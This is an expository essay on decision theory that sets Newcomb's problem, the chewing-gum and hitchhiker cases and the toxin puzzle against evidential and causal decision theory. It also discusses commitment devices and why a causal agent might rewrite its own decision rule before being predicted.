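# Timeless decision theory and agents that bind themselves before they are predicted

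## Newcomb's problem and the two standard theories of choice

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose among acts, given its beliefs and desires. In most decision problems, the agent acts and the consequences follow. Some problems add a predictor, who forecasts the agent's choice and acts on the forecast before the agent chooses. A bank does something like this when it assesses a borrower, as does anyone who decides whether to trust a promise.

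When a predictor's response matters more to an agent than what is at stake in a later choice, the agent can benefit from being the kind that will accept a loss in that choice. An agent that sees the prediction coming then has a reason to bind itself beforehand. Defenders of timeless decision theory, a newer rule of choice, claim that an agent can get the same benefits without binding itself, even when the prediction has already been made. Understanding why anyone would want such a rule requires knowing the two older rules it competes with and Newcomb's problem, a puzzle about boxes on which those two disagree.

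### The two boxes

William Newcomb, a physicist in California, devised the puzzle. The philosopher Robert Nozick learned of it at a cocktail party through a mutual friend, a Princeton mathematician, according to Slate's *Thinking Inside the Boxes* (2002). Nozick wrote about it in his dissertation and then in an article, and so many philosophers took it up that the term "Newcombmania" appeared in the *Journal of Philosophy*.

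Nozick (1969), in *Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice*, asks the reader to imagine a being that has often predicted the reader's choices and has never, as far as the reader knows, been wrong about them. The being has also done well at predicting the choices of other people, many of them similar to the reader, who faced this same situation.

An agent faces two boxes, a transparent one holding $1,000 and an opaque one holding either $1,000,000 or nothing. She may take only the opaque box ("one-boxing") or take both ("two-boxing"). Before she arrived, a predictor forecast her choice. It put the $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it forecast one-boxing and left the box empty if it forecast two-boxing. She knows all of this, including that nothing she does now can change what the opaque box contains.

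| | Predictor forecast one box | Predictor forecast two boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Agent takes one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Agent takes both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Versions of the problem differ in their details. Schmidtz and Wright (2008) point out in *What Nozick Did for Decision Theory* that both boxes were opaque in Nozick's original, and that he gave no figure for the predictor's accuracy. Some details are meant to ensure that only the money and the prediction matter to the choice. Nozick stipulated that if the predictor expects the agent to choose at random, it leaves out the million dollars. In Arbital's *Newcomb's Problem*, the visible $1,000 burns up if the agent leaves it behind, so nobody else can collect it later, and the predictor never plays twice with the same person, so the agent has no reputation to build.

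Nozick reported that almost everyone he asked found the answer obvious, but that they split about evenly on what it was. Philosophers still disagree. In the 2009 PhilPapers survey, 31% favoured taking two boxes, 21% favoured taking one, and 47% gave some other answer. In the 2020 survey, 39.0% favoured two boxes and 31.2% favoured one.

### Two ways to calculate

Both standard theories tell an agent to maximise expected utility, which is an average of how good the possible outcomes are, weighted by their probabilities. They disagree about which probabilities to use, but the probability of each outcome has to depend somehow on the act. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* illustrates this with a student deciding whether to study for an exam. He reasons that he should not, because studying is wasted effort whether he is going to pass or fail. He overlooks that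 studying makes passing more likely.

Evidential decision theory (EDT) makes it depend in the way that evidence does. The agent asks how probable each state of the world is on the supposition that she performs the act, and picks the act that would be the best news:

V(A) = Σᵢ P(Sᵢ | A) × u(A & Sᵢ)

Here A is an act, and S₁, S₂, ... are the possible states of the world, exactly one of which obtains. The term u(A & Sᵢ) measures how good the agent considers doing A when the state is Sᵢ. P(Sᵢ | A) is the conditional probability of the state given the act, defined as P(Sᵢ & A) divided by P(A) when P(A) is not zero. Σᵢ sums the products over all the states. V(A) is the act's value as news.

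Causal decision theory (CDT) replaces the conditional probability with one that follows causes:

U(A) = Σᵢ P(A > Sᵢ) × u(A & Sᵢ)

Everything is as before except for A > Sᵢ, which stands for the sentence "if the agent were to do A, then Sᵢ would hold". The philosopher Robert Stalnaker proposed the formula in a 1972 letter to David Lewis. On his earlier account of such sentences, this one is true when Sᵢ holds in the nearest possible world where the agent does A, meaning the one most like the actual world. Allan Gibbard and William Harper developed the proposal in print in 1978, and the letters V and U are theirs.

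The two quantities differ whenever an act is evidence of something it does not cause. Suppose someone tosses a coin of unknown bias and gets heads. That is some evidence that the next toss will also land heads, but the first toss does not affect the second. EDT takes this kind of link into account, while CDT ignores it.

Stalnaker's formula has a snag, which the same coin shows. It may be neither true that the coin would land heads if someone tossed it, nor true that it would land tails, and then the probabilities in the formula need not add up to one. Lewis avoided the trouble in 1981 by building causation into the states themselves:

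U(A) = Σᵢ P(Kᵢ) × u(Kᵢ & A)

Each Kᵢ is a "dependency hypothesis", a complete account of how the things the agent cares about do and do not depend causally on what she does now. Her act cannot affect which of these hypotheses is true, so she uses the same unconditional probability, P(Kᵢ), for every act she evaluates. Brian Skyrms's closely related version separates the factors an agent can influence from those she cannot. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the choice among these formulations makes no difference in Newcomb's problem.

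Now put the boxes through both formulas. Let p be the predictor's accuracy: the probability that its forecast was right, given whichever choice the agent makes. Assume also that each extra dollar is worth as much to her as the last, so that dollars can stand in for utility. On EDT:

V(one box) = p × 1,000,000 + (1 − p) × 0 = 1,000,000p

V(two boxes) = (1 − p) × 1,001,000 + p × 1,000 = 1,000,000(1 − p) + 1,000

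Under EDT, the expected value of one-boxing exceeds that of two-boxing by 1,000,000(2p − 1) − 1,000 dollars, where p is the predictor's accuracy. For a predictor that is right nine times in ten, the values are $900,000 and $101,000, a difference of $799,000. The two values are equal at p = 0.5005, so EDT favours one-boxing even if the predictor is only slightly better than a coin toss. The break-even accuracy is this low because the hidden prize is a thousand times the visible one. With a hidden prize M and a visible prize T, it is 1/2 + T/(2M), so if the transparent box held $500,000, the predictor would have to be right more than three times in four for EDT to favour leaving it.

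On CDT, p drops out of the comparison. The agent has some probability, call it q, that the million is in the box. Since her choice does not cause the forecast, q is the same whether she supposes that she takes one box or two:

U(one box) = 1,000,000q

U(two boxes) = 1,000,000q + 1,000

Two-boxing has an expected payoff $1,000 higher than one-boxing, whatever probability q the agent assigns to the opaque box being full. An agent who trusts the predictor and expects to two-box might put q at 1%, which gives expected payoffs of $10,000 for one-boxing and $11,000 for two-boxing. If she were nearly sure that the box was full, both payoffs would be much larger, but they would still differ by $1,000.

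### Why each side is so confident

The case for taking both boxes can be made without the causal formula, using only the payoff table and the principle of dominance, which many people accept before they have heard of either theory. It says that if one act turns out better than another in every possible state, the agent should choose it. If the million is there, taking both boxes yields $1,001,000 rather than $1,000,000. If it is not, taking both yields $1,000 rather than nothing. Nozick returned to the puzzle in a 1974 Scientific American column, where he asked what to choose when other people can see into the opaque box from the far side. An onlooker who cared about the agent would hope in every case that the agent takes both. It seems perverse to act against advice that one knows a better-informed friend would give, whatever she saw.

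But the student's argument for not studying was also a dominance argument, and a bad one. A standard requirement, found in the textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, is that the states in a decision table must be independent of the acts. The student's table violates this requirement because whether he passes depends on whether he studies. Many readers who wrote to Scientific American made the same complaint about the boxes. They argued that dominance does not apply because the million is far more likely to be in the box given one-boxing than given two-boxing, so the states are not independent of the acts.

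This is a good objection if "independent" means probabilistically independent. Two-boxers reply that only causal independence matters, and that the choice has no causal effect on the contents of the box. The exam example doesn't settle which reading is right, because passing depends both probabilistically and causally on studying. The dispute over dominance is therefore the same as the dispute between EDT and CDT.

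One-boxers point out that nearly everyone who takes one box gets a million dollars, while people who take both get a thousand. Leslie (1991) makes this argument most forcefully. His chooser has already faced the boxes twenty thousand times, often deciding at the last moment and as randomly as he could, and every time the note in the opaque box showed that the predictor had foreseen his choice. Given that record, he could hardly hope to find the million if he took both boxes. A bystander would give long odds against it, and the chooser would be foolish to bet on it.

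CDT's calculation is also odd because it compares the acts using a figure the agent would reject as soon as she one-boxed. The agent who put q at 1% calculated an expected $10,000 from one-boxing, but if she found herself taking only the opaque box, she should expect about a million.

*Two-boxing is irrational* makes a related argument about aims. An agent who has come to think that she will take both boxes can't say she is trying to get the million, since she believes it isn't there. The only aim left that favours her choice is to get more than she would if she one-boxed, and the paper contends that this is not an intelligible aim by which to justify a choice. A causal decision theorist will answer that a chooser ought to have exactly this aim, because she is picking among the options open to her and wants the one that leaves her better off than the others would.

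Some people who are unsure whether to one-box when the predictor is 90% accurate think one-boxing is plainly correct when the predictor is certain to be right, because the only possible outcomes are then $1,000,000 and $1,000. Howard Sobel, a defender of CDT, disagreed. He argued that even with a perfect predictor, a one-boxer who gets $1,000,000 could have had $1,001,000. His position is at least consistent, because if the causal argument works at all, it works at every level of accuracy. A two-boxer who switches to one-boxing only when the predictor is certain to be right needs to explain why 99.9% accuracy was not enough.

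Two-boxers usually answer the complaint that they win less money by saying that the predictor has chosen to reward irrational people. Both camps do their arithmetic correctly, but they disagree about which average is the right one to compute.

EDT and CDT also disagree in cases that don't involve a being with strange powers. In the prisoner's dilemma, two people in separate rooms each choose whether to cooperate. Each does better by refusing, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both refuse. Lewis, and Gibbard and Harper, observed that if the two are psychological twins who know that they think alike, each faces a Newcomb problem in which the twin's choice plays the part of the box. Each may reason that cooperating would be excellent news about the twin's choice but would do nothing to bring it about. EDT recommends cooperating, and CDT recommends refusing.

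### The chewing-gum case

EDT's formula appears to lead to terrible medical decisions, although one might conclude from Newcomb's problem alone that EDT is right.

Suppose a study finds that people who chew gum die of throat abscesses much more often than people who don't. A second study then finds the reason. A certain gene makes people prone to abscesses, and it also makes them inclined to chew gum. The gum itself is mildly protective. Sorted by gene, the (fictional) death rates look like this:

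| | Has the gene | Lacks the gene |
|---|---|---|
| Chews gum | 89% die | 8% die |
| Does not chew gum | 99% die | 11% die |

Chewing is safer in both columns. It lowers the risk of death by ten percentage points for people with the gene and by three for people without it. Chewers die more often only because so many of them have the gene.

Suppose that nine in ten chewers carry the gene and one in ten abstainers do. The probability of death given that one chews is then 0.9 × 89% + 0.1 × 8%, or about 81%. Given that one abstains, it is 0.1 × 99% + 0.9 × 11%, or about 20%. EDT, applied in this simple way, therefore recommends abstaining, because it is much better news. But abstaining does not remove the gene. The agent gives up a little protection in exchange for evidence that she lacks it. CDT treats the probability of having the gene as the same whether or not she chews, just as it treated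 the probability of a full box as fixed, so it recommends chewing.

Philosophers also know this as Solomon's problem, after Gibbard and Harper's story about a biblical king who wants to send for another man's wife. Uncharismatic kings tend to act unjustly and to lose their thrones, but their bearing provokes the revolts, not their unjust acts. Sending for her would give the king evidence that he is uncharismatic and so at risk of a revolt, but it would not help cause one.

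Defenders of EDT reply with the "tickle defence". They argue that a gene can hardly make people chew gum except by giving them a craving for it, which an agent can notice. Once she notices the craving, she already has the evidence that she may carry the gene. Among people with the same craving, those who chew are no more likely to carry the gene than those who resist, so EDT permits chewing. This reply works only if the gene acts through something the agent can detect. If it influences her choice without leaving any trace she can notice, EDT again wrongly recommends against chewing. The defence also seems weaker in Newcomb's problem, where the predictor forecasts her final choice, including any effect of her reflecting on her own inclinations.

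So CDT seems right about the gum, while many people think EDT is right about the boxes. These judgments are hard to reconcile because in both cases the act is a sign of an earlier condition that it does not cause. A theory that recommends both chewing the gum and taking one box, as timeless decision theory is meant to, has to rely on a difference between the gene and the predictor that is missing from both formulas.

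### Parfit's hitchhiker

The two standard theories both lose in a third case, which goes back to the philosopher Derek Parfit. A traveller is dying of thirst in the desert when a driver pulls up. The driver is entirely selfish and very good at reading faces. Taking the traveller to town would cost him $20. She has no money with her but can get some in town, and she promises him $100 when they arrive. He would gladly make the trip for that, since he would clear $80, but he would lose $20 if she didn't pay. So he looks at her and predicts whether she will pay.

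If he thinks the traveller will pay with probability r, he expects to gain 100r − 20 dollars by saving her, which is positive when r is above one in five. She therefore survives if she can raise his confidence above that level, even if he isn't sure she will pay.

Suppose she is now in town, at the cash machine. On CDT she should not pay, because the rescue is over, paying cannot cause it, and refusing saves her $100. On EDT she should not pay either. In Newcomb's problem one-boxing was good news because the agent did not know what the opaque box held, but this traveller already knows that the driver rescued her. The probability that she was rescued is 1 whether she pays or refuses, so paying brings no good news and costs her $100.

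If the driver reads faces as well as he does in the story, a traveller who will reason like this in town never gets there, because he sees that she won't pay and drives off. She may promise sincerely, but he is predicting what she will do at the cash machine, where her theory, whichever of the two it is, will give her no reason to keep the promise. She dies even though she would gladly give $100 to live, because nothing would make her pay once she was safe.

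### Before the prediction

Before the driver has looked at her, the traveller in the desert would welcome anything that guaranteed she would pay. Such a step is a binding, meaning something an agent does now that fixes a later choice, whatever she would then prefer. On either theory, the traveller should bind herself if she can, because the driver will respond to the binding.

The same holds for the boxes. Suppose that before the predictor makes its forecast, the agent is offered a free and irrevocable binding to one box, and the predictor can read this binding as well as it reads anything else about her. Because the binding would be a cause of the forecast, CDT now includes its effect on the contents of the box. If she binds herself, she can expect 1,000,000p dollars. If she doesn't, and later takes both boxes, she can expect 1,000,000(1 − p) + 1,000 dollars. These are the same two sums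 used in EDT's comparison at the moment of choice, and with p at 0.9 the binding is worth $799,000 under CDT.

An agent who follows EDT would take one box anyway and so does not need the binding, but she ranks the two futures in the same order. Causal decision theorists can accept all this and still defend two-boxing. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they may hold that it is rational to cultivate a disposition to one-box, meaning a settled fact about how one would choose, even though the act of one-boxing is irrational. CDT and EDT therefore agree that, before the prediction, it would be good to be bound to one-box, but they disagree about what an unbound agent should do once the prediction has been made.

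## Ways of binding oneself before a prediction

A CDT agent who knows that a predictor will soon examine her can try in several ways to make sure she takes only one box. She can put the transparent box out of reach or sign a contract that fines her for taking it. She can also resolve firmly to leave it, rewrite her decision procedure so that it picks one box, or simply intend to take only one. People call all of these "committing", but they change different things about her situation, and an intention alone may not bind her.

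### Five things called commitment

Removing an option doesn't change the agent's beliefs, desires or reasoning. Ulysses, tied to the mast while his ship passes the Sirens, wants to go to them as much as an untied man would, but he can't, so he has no decision to make.

A fine changes the payoffs and leaves the options open. Suppose the agent signs a contract, before the predictor looks at her, under which she forfeits $2,000 if she takes both boxes. As before, let q be her probability that the million is in the opaque box. CDT now gives:

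U(one box) = 1,000,000q

U(two boxes) = 1,000,000q + 1,000 − 2,000 = 1,000,000q − 1,000

With a $2,000 fine for taking both boxes, an agent who takes both ends up $1,000 worse off than if she had taken only the opaque box, whatever it holds. Even an unmodified CDT agent therefore takes only the opaque box. She still makes a choice, using the same decision rule as before. Any fine above $1,000 would have the same effect, and she never pays it, because she never takes both. But if the transparent box turned out to hold $5,000, she would take both, pay the $2,000 and keep the other $3,000. She could not do this if she had put the transparent box out of reach.

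In a 1960 passage that appears in *Commitment Tactics*, the economist Thomas Schelling described two ways union negotiators can bind themselves. The negotiators want management to believe that they could not accept less than $2 even if they wished to. They can remove the option of settling for less by stirring up the members until the negotiators no longer control them. They can also create a penalty for settling for less by making sure that they would lose their posts if they did.

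A firm resolution changes neither the options nor the payoffs. In *Timeless Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky (2010) imagines that humans surrounded by chocolate-chip cookies have evolved the ability to stick to diets by making resolutions that they carry out automatically, with no chance to reconsider. Someone with this ability could resolve to take one box and, when the time came, would do so without reconsidering whether to take both.

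An agent who rewrites her decision procedure still weighs the acts again when she faces the boxes, but she uses a different rule. She makes the comparison the new rule requires and takes one box. That choice would have been wrong under her old rule, which she no longer uses.

Of the ways an agent can bind herself before a prediction, forming an intention changes the least. Kavka's *The Toxin Puzzle* (1983) describes intentions as dispositions to act that rest on reasons for acting. If an agent merely intends to take one box, her options, payoffs and decision procedure stay the same, and she can drop the plan when she sees a reason to.

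| What the agent does beforehand | What changes | What happens at the boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Removes an option | The acts open to her | She has nothing left to decide |
| Attaches a fine | The payoff of one act | She chooses by her old rule |
| Resolves firmly | Her readiness to reconsider | She follows the plan without weighing the acts again |
| Rewrites her decision procedure | The rule she uses to compare acts | She chooses by the new rule |
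| Forms an intention | What she plans to do | She chooses by her old rule and may drop the plan |

Philosophers often use "binding" for something stronger than a fine. In *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding*, Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne (2003) describe an agent who binds herself by setting herself irrevocably on a plan. She can't reconsider it afterwards, so she has no future decisions to make. They suggest that she might do this by turning herself into someone who will follow the plan unreflectively.

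In *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem*, Schwarz argues that an agent who binds herself turns her future self into an automaton that is sure to take one box. The future self carries out a plan and no longer decides anything. Schwarz can therefore say that a rational agent might end up taking one box even though nobody can rationally decide to. His point applies when the agent removes an option or makes a resolution that really does rule out second thoughts. It doesn't apply to the fine, because the fined agent decides in the ordinary way and CDT approves of her choice. It also seems not to apply to an agent who rewrites her decision procedure, since she may deliberate as carefully as before and reach a different answer, though whether that answer is rational is a separate dispute.

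Meacham (2010), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, also notes that the ability to bind oneself could mean having extra options or having extra willpower. An agent with extra options can choose a whole strategy at any point and go straight to the outcome it would have led to. An agent with extra willpower can make a plan and reliably keep to it. Meacham argues that willpower is no use to someone who follows a standard decision theory at every step. If she plans only what her theory would have her do anyway, willpower gains her nothing, and if she plans something else and does it, she has stopped following the theory. This seems right, and it is why a CDT agent looks for an act that her theory already recommends and that she can perform now, such as signing a contract.

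### When binding pays

Binding helps an agent only if it changes what the agent later does, takes effect before the prediction, is detectable by the predictor, and lasts until the agent chooses.

If the contract fines the agent only $500, taking both boxes still gains her $500, so she takes both, as she would have without the contract. A predictor that has read the contract foresees this and leaves the opaque box empty. After the fine she has $500, instead of the $1,000 she would have had if she had never signed.

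A CDT agent counts only the effects of binding herself, so it matters whether she can do it before the prediction is made. Meacham describes a predictor that makes its forecast before the agent is born. Nothing she does can cause the forecast, so on CDT binding herself to one box is worth $1,000,000q, where q is her probability that the million is in the box, and staying free is worth $1,000 more. She therefore turns down the binding even if it costs nothing.

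In Gibbard and Harper's version of the problem, both boxes are transparent, and an EDT agent needs to bind herself before she looks at them. Once she has seen the contents, she takes both boxes, for the same reason that Parfit's traveller refuses to pay once he is safe in town. Until she looks, binding herself is still excellent news about what she will find, so she can do it even long after the predictor has made its forecast.

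The predictor will not detect a contract that the agent signs in secret. Suppose that it always recognises a CDT agent and, unless it notices a binding, predicts that she will take both boxes. If it misses the contract, it leaves the opaque box empty, and she takes only that box and gets nothing. Without the contract, she would have taken both boxes and got $1,000. If the predictor notices the contract with probability d, signing has an expected value of 1,000,000d dollars. This exceeds $1,000 when d is above one in a thousand, so signing can be worthwhile even if the predictor will probably miss the contract.

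In the chewing-gum case, an agent who binds herself to give up gum does not change whether she carries the gene, so a CDT agent has no reason to do it. Yudkowsky takes the contrast with Newcomb's problem as preliminary evidence that the two problems differ in structure, although many two-boxers treat them as the same. A causal decision theorist can accept this difference, because in Newcomb's problem binding oneself beforehand affects the prediction.

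Binding also has to hold. A promise to oneself usually doesn't, because the person who made it can release herself from it. A fine may not hold either if a court enforces it only some of the time. If the chance of enforcement is 40%, the expected cost of a $2,000 fine for taking both boxes is $800. That is less than the extra $1,000 from taking both, so a CDT agent will still take them. The fine deters her only if the chance of enforcement is above one half.

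Arntzenius and colleagues describe a case in which almost perfect reliability doesn't help. Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces and offers them to Eve one at a time, faster and faster, so that he finishes within the hour. She may eat as many as she likes, but if she takes infinitely many, God expels her from the Garden. One more piece never turns a finite number into an infinite one, so whatever else she does, she is better off taking the piece in front of her. If she is sure that taking it won't influence her later choices, Arntzenius and colleagues hold that she is rationally required to take it, and so to take them all. She could avoid expulsion by binding herself to stop after a million pieces. But suppose that at each later piece she has an independent chance of one in ten million of giving in. Then, with probability 1, she will still take infinitely many pieces. An agent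 in Newcomb's problem makes only one choice, so the same failure rate would hardly matter to her.

Eve's values never change in this story, and Arntzenius and colleagues hold that she makes no mistake at any step. They conclude that rational agents do worse in some situations because they can't bind themselves, and that this inability is not a defect in their rationality. Meacham turns this idea into a principle: if a decision theory gives a strange result only for agents who can't bind themselves, the result doesn't count against the theory. He rejects the principle, but he also points out that it would not answer the complaint against CDT that two-boxers end up poor, because a CDT agent who can bind herself perfectly still gets only the thousand if the predictor made its prediction before she was born.

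### Paying to be bound

All the bindings so far have been free. The philosopher Edward McClennen described a two-player game in which one player has reason to pay for one, and Yudkowsky uses it to introduce the subject. Row moves first and Column moves second. In each cell, Row's payoff comes first:

| | Column plays No-U | Column plays U |
|---|---|---|
| Row plays No-D | 4, 3 | 1, 4 |
| Row plays D | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

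Column does better with U whatever Row has done, getting 4 instead of 3 if Row played No-D, and 2 instead of 1 if Row played D. Row can see this, so she expects U and plays D, which gives her 2 instead of the 1 she would get from No-D. Each gets 2, though both would have preferred No-D and No-U, where Row gets 4 and Column gets 3.

This looks like the prisoner's dilemma, but only Column is tempted to defect even when the other player cooperates. If Row could count on No-U, she would play No-D and get 4 instead of 3. McClennen therefore traces the problem to Column's own disposition to maximise, which deters Row from playing No-D.

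Column is in much the same position as someone facing Newcomb's boxes. Taking both boxes corresponds to U, and the predictor, like Row, responds to what it expects. The payoffs of $1,001,000, $1,000,000, $1,000 and nothing correspond to Column's 4, 3, 2 and 1. In *A robust resolution of Newcomb's paradox*, Weber (2016) recounts John Broome's example from economics, which has the same structure. A government would most like to expand the money supply when nobody expects it, because this raises employment. Its second choice is not to expand when nobody expects it to. Its third is an expansion that everybody expects, which only produces inflation. Its last is not to expand when people expect it to, which causes a recession. Whatever people expect, the government does better by expanding, so they expect it to expand, and the result is inflation.

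Suppose Column can buy a device that makes U impossible but reduces his payoff in the good outcome from 3 to 2.8. If Row knows about the device, she plays No-D, and Column gets 2.8 instead of the 2 he would get without it. He should therefore buy it, and he should be willing to pay up to 1 for it.

Column takes a risk, because if Row doesn't know about the device she will play D, and he will be stuck playing No-U, which gives him his worst outcome. Let d be the probability that Row notices, and assume that Column pays the 0.2 either way. His expected payoff is then 2.8d + 0.8(1 − d), which is greater than 2 only if d is above 60%. Yudkowsky suggests a better device, one that commits Column to No-U only if Row plays No-D. If Row misses it and plays D, Column is free to answer with U and gets 1.8 after paying for the device. With this version, d only has to be above 20%.

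McClennen would still call the purchase a second-best solution. A *sophisticated* chooser predicts what she will do later, treats it as a fact about the world, and chooses the best option given that fact. Column is being sophisticated when he pays 0.2 to stop himself from playing U. So is the alcoholic in one of Meacham's examples, who would like to enjoy the atmosphere at the local bar without drinking but stays at home because she expects that she would drink if she went. A *resolute* chooser adopts the plan she likes best and then follows it. A resolute alcoholic would go to the bar and not drink. A resolute Column would play No-U without buying anything and would get the full 3, provided that Row could tell what kind of player he was.

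McClennen, in *Rationality, Constitutions, and the Ethics of Rules*, objects that binding devices use up scarce resources and even then work only partially. Andreou, in *Commitment and Resoluteness in Rational Choice*, adds that if a rational agent can be resolute, spending resources on a device may be needlessly roundabout. It is harder to say whether a rational agent can be resolute. Andreou describes resoluteness as a willingness to stick to a plan even when it conflicts with one's preferences from one's present point of view. This sounds like acting against one's own judgment, and a defender of CDT will say that no rational agent does that.

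McClennen denies any such conflict in a note to *Constrained Maximization and Resolute Choice* (1988), where he says that his rational agent never acts against the preferences she has, at the time of choice, among the actions open to her. She may prefer the outcome of defecting, considered separately, but once she has adopted a plan, she prefers the act of keeping to it. If people can work like this, they can be resolute without having to force themselves. However, this requires preferences among acts that depend on earlier plans. A CDT agent who cares only about dollars doesn't have such preferences, so to become resolute she would have to change her preferences as well as her plans.

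### Binding against oneself and binding to influence others

Ulysses and Column both restrict their own later choices, but for different reasons. Ulysses expects the Sirens to change what he wants, so he binds himself to protect his present preferences from his future ones.

More ordinary agents have the same trouble. Andreou describes someone who wants a comfortable retirement and would like to start saving from her next pay cheque, but who prefers to spend the money she has today. When the next pay cheque arrives, she prefers to spend that too, because she gives extra weight to whatever is close at hand. She is not *dynamically consistent*, a term Yudkowsky credits to the economist Robert Strotz, writing in 1955. A dynamically consistent agent decides by a rule that gives the same answer whenever she applies it, so she doesn't need to bind herself in advance or rely on willpower.

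Column's preferences never change. He would rather play U against No-D both when he buys the device and when he comes to move. He buys it only because it changes what Row does. Schelling made this kind of binding famous. In *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*, he recalls getting the idea that "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself" in graduate school, while reading reviews of *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior*, though not the book itself. He then spent five years in foreign-aid and military negotiations in Europe and Washington, where he saw it in practice all the time.

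A private resolution is enough if the only problem is one's own future self, as long as the resolution holds. When the aim is to influence somebody else, that person has to know about the resolution, so Column's may be worthless if he keeps it to himself.

A CDT agent facing a future Newcomb problem has the same motive as Column. She will always prefer $1,001,000 to $1,000,000, and she binds herself to affect the forecast. But unlike most observers, the predictor can read a mental resolution as easily as a signed contract, so she doesn't need the contract if she can make an unbreakable resolution.

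EDT agents sometimes have a third motive for binding themselves, to protect themselves from information. Meacham takes an example from Arntzenius in which the Yankees have a 90% chance of winning each of ten games against the Red Sox. A bet on the Yankees wins $1 or loses $2, and a bet on the Red Sox wins $2 or loses $1. Betting on the Yankees every time has an expected gain of $7, and betting on the Red Sox every time has an expected loss of $7. Before each bet, an infallible predictor tells the agent whether she will win it. An agent who follows EDT bets on the Red Sox either way, since winning $2 is better than winning $1 and losing $1 is better than losing $2. She therefore expects to lose $7 over the series, and before hearing any predictions she would bind herself to betting on the Yankees. Her preferences stay the same throughout, and binding herself doesn't affect who wins the games.

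Yudkowsky challenges CDT by asking whether it is dynamically inconsistent, given that its followers need to bind themselves before a Newcomb problem. Causal decision theorists can reply that they are like Column rather than Ulysses, because their preferences don't reverse and deciding early has an effect that deciding late lacks.

Yudkowsky answers that the predictor foresees last-minute decisions as well as early ones. Someone who takes one box therefore gets the same outcome whether she decided last week or a second ago, so he thinks a good rule should not depend on when she decided. He admits that this argument barely disguises the original disagreement over whether to judge decisions by what agents receive, as he does, or by what they bring about, as his opponents do.

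### The toxin puzzle

A CDT agent would not need any of these devices if she could form the intention to take one box and the predictor read her intentions. Kavka's puzzle is about whether anyone can form an intention in order to get the reward for having it.

A billionaire offers you a deal involving a vial of toxin that would make you painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. What he pays for is your intention at midnight. If you then mean to drink the toxin the following afternoon, you will get a million dollars in the morning, hours before you are due to drink it. A brain scanner will check your intention, and you are confident that it works. You don't have to drink the toxin to get the money, and you are free to change your mind.

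You would be willing to be ill for a day for a million dollars, so you would drink the toxin if you had to. But by the afternoon you will either have the money or not, and drinking won't change that, so you will have a good reason not to drink and no reason to do it. You can see all this before midnight. You can't solve the problem by planning to form the intention now and abandon it in the morning, because somebody who plans to abandon an intention doesn't have it and at most, as Kavka says, intends to intend.

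Your son, a strategist at the Pentagon, suggests that you bind yourself to drink the toxin. You could sign an agreement to give everything you own to your least favourite political party if you don't drink, or hire a hitman to kill you if you don't. Either penalty would work, because you would still have a reason to drink in the afternoon and so could sincerely intend to. But your daughter, a lawyer, has read the contract and says it rules out outside incentives, hypnosis and deliberate forgetting.

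Kavka concludes that intentions are only partly under our control. You can't believe something just because believing it would benefit you, since your beliefs depend on your evidence. He thinks your intentions likewise depend on your reasons for acting, and a reward for having an intention is not a reason to perform the act. His conclusion rests on his account of intentions. He notes that if intentions were commands people give themselves, you would only have to issue the command at midnight.

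The difficulty remains even if the scanner is less reliable. In *Mathematizing the Toxin Puzzle*, Wapner (2024) models a lie detector that tests a player's stated intention and is sometimes wrong. He puts the accuracy of current lie detection between 70% and 80%. At 75%, a player who falsely claimed that she intended to drink would have a one in four chance of getting the million, compared with three in four if she were sincere, so she would still gain a lot by really intending to drink. Wapner finds that the course of action his model recommends is irrational, and therefore useless to a rational player.

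Someone who expects to take both boxes is in a similar position. She can see that when the time comes, CDT will give her a reason to take the thousand and no reason to leave it, so wanting the million is not enough to make her intend to take one box. With a $2,000 fine for taking both, she can easily intend to take one, because she will have a reason to do it. She could also intend it if she already followed a rule of keeping to the plan that was best before the prediction. That rule would also let her meet the terms of the billionaire's offer. She would expect to drink the toxin, the scanner would detect her intention at midnight, and the next afternoon she would drink it and be ill for a day.

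## Why a causal agent has reason to change itself in advance

A CDT agent can't sincerely intend to take one box, but an agent whose rule is to keep to the best earlier plan can. So if a CDT agent expects to meet a predictor and can rewrite her own decision procedure, she has a reason, by CDT's own standard, to adopt some other rule.

### The argument from CDT's own premises

The argument has five steps:

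1. The agent expects to face Newcomb's problem, and the predictor has not yet examined her.
2. When it does, it will base its forecast on her disposition, meaning how she would choose.
3. By rewriting her decision procedure now, she can give herself the disposition to take one box.
4. Rewriting would therefore cause the predictor to forecast one-boxing and to put the million in the opaque box.
5. CDT ranks acts by the expected utility of their effects, so it ranks rewriting above leaving the procedure alone.

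Whether a causal agent has reason to change herself in advance depends largely on what the predictor examines. *Decisions in Dynamic Settings* presents three problems built like Newcomb's, in which the predictor bases the forecast on a psychological state that also causes the agent's choice. According to CDT, an agent already facing the boxes can change only her choice. If she modifies herself beforehand, she changes the psychological state, and therefore both the forecast and the choice.

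Yudkowsky considers a very small rewrite, after which the agent's procedure still picks the act with the best expected causal consequences, except that in Newcomb's problem it takes only the opaque box. With a predictor that is right nine times in ten, this rewrite is worth $799,000 on CDT, the same as the free binding to one box. EDT gives one-boxing the same advantage at the moment of choice. The figures agree because both calculations include the link between how the agent chooses and what the predictor forecasts. EDT includes it because the choice is evidence of the forecast, while CDT includes it here because the rewrite would help to cause the forecast.

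An agent who isn't sure she will face the problem has to multiply this gain by m, the probability that she will face a Newcomb problem whose forecast is made after the rewrite. Earlier forecasts don't count because she can't influence them. If rewriting doesn't change m, it is worth 799,000m dollars. At m = 1% that is $7,990, and a rewrite that costs $100 pays for itself if m is above about one in 8,000.

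In a comment on the online essay *Can you control the past*, two imaginary believers in CDT, Alice and Bob, agree that they should take both boxes if the problem takes them by surprise. Alice proposes committing to one box now, just in case. Bob doesn't object, but he doubts that the commitment is worth much, because they are very unlikely to meet this exact scenario. If the chance is one in a million, the commitment is worth about 80 cents. Bob disputes the size of m but accepts the rest of the argument.

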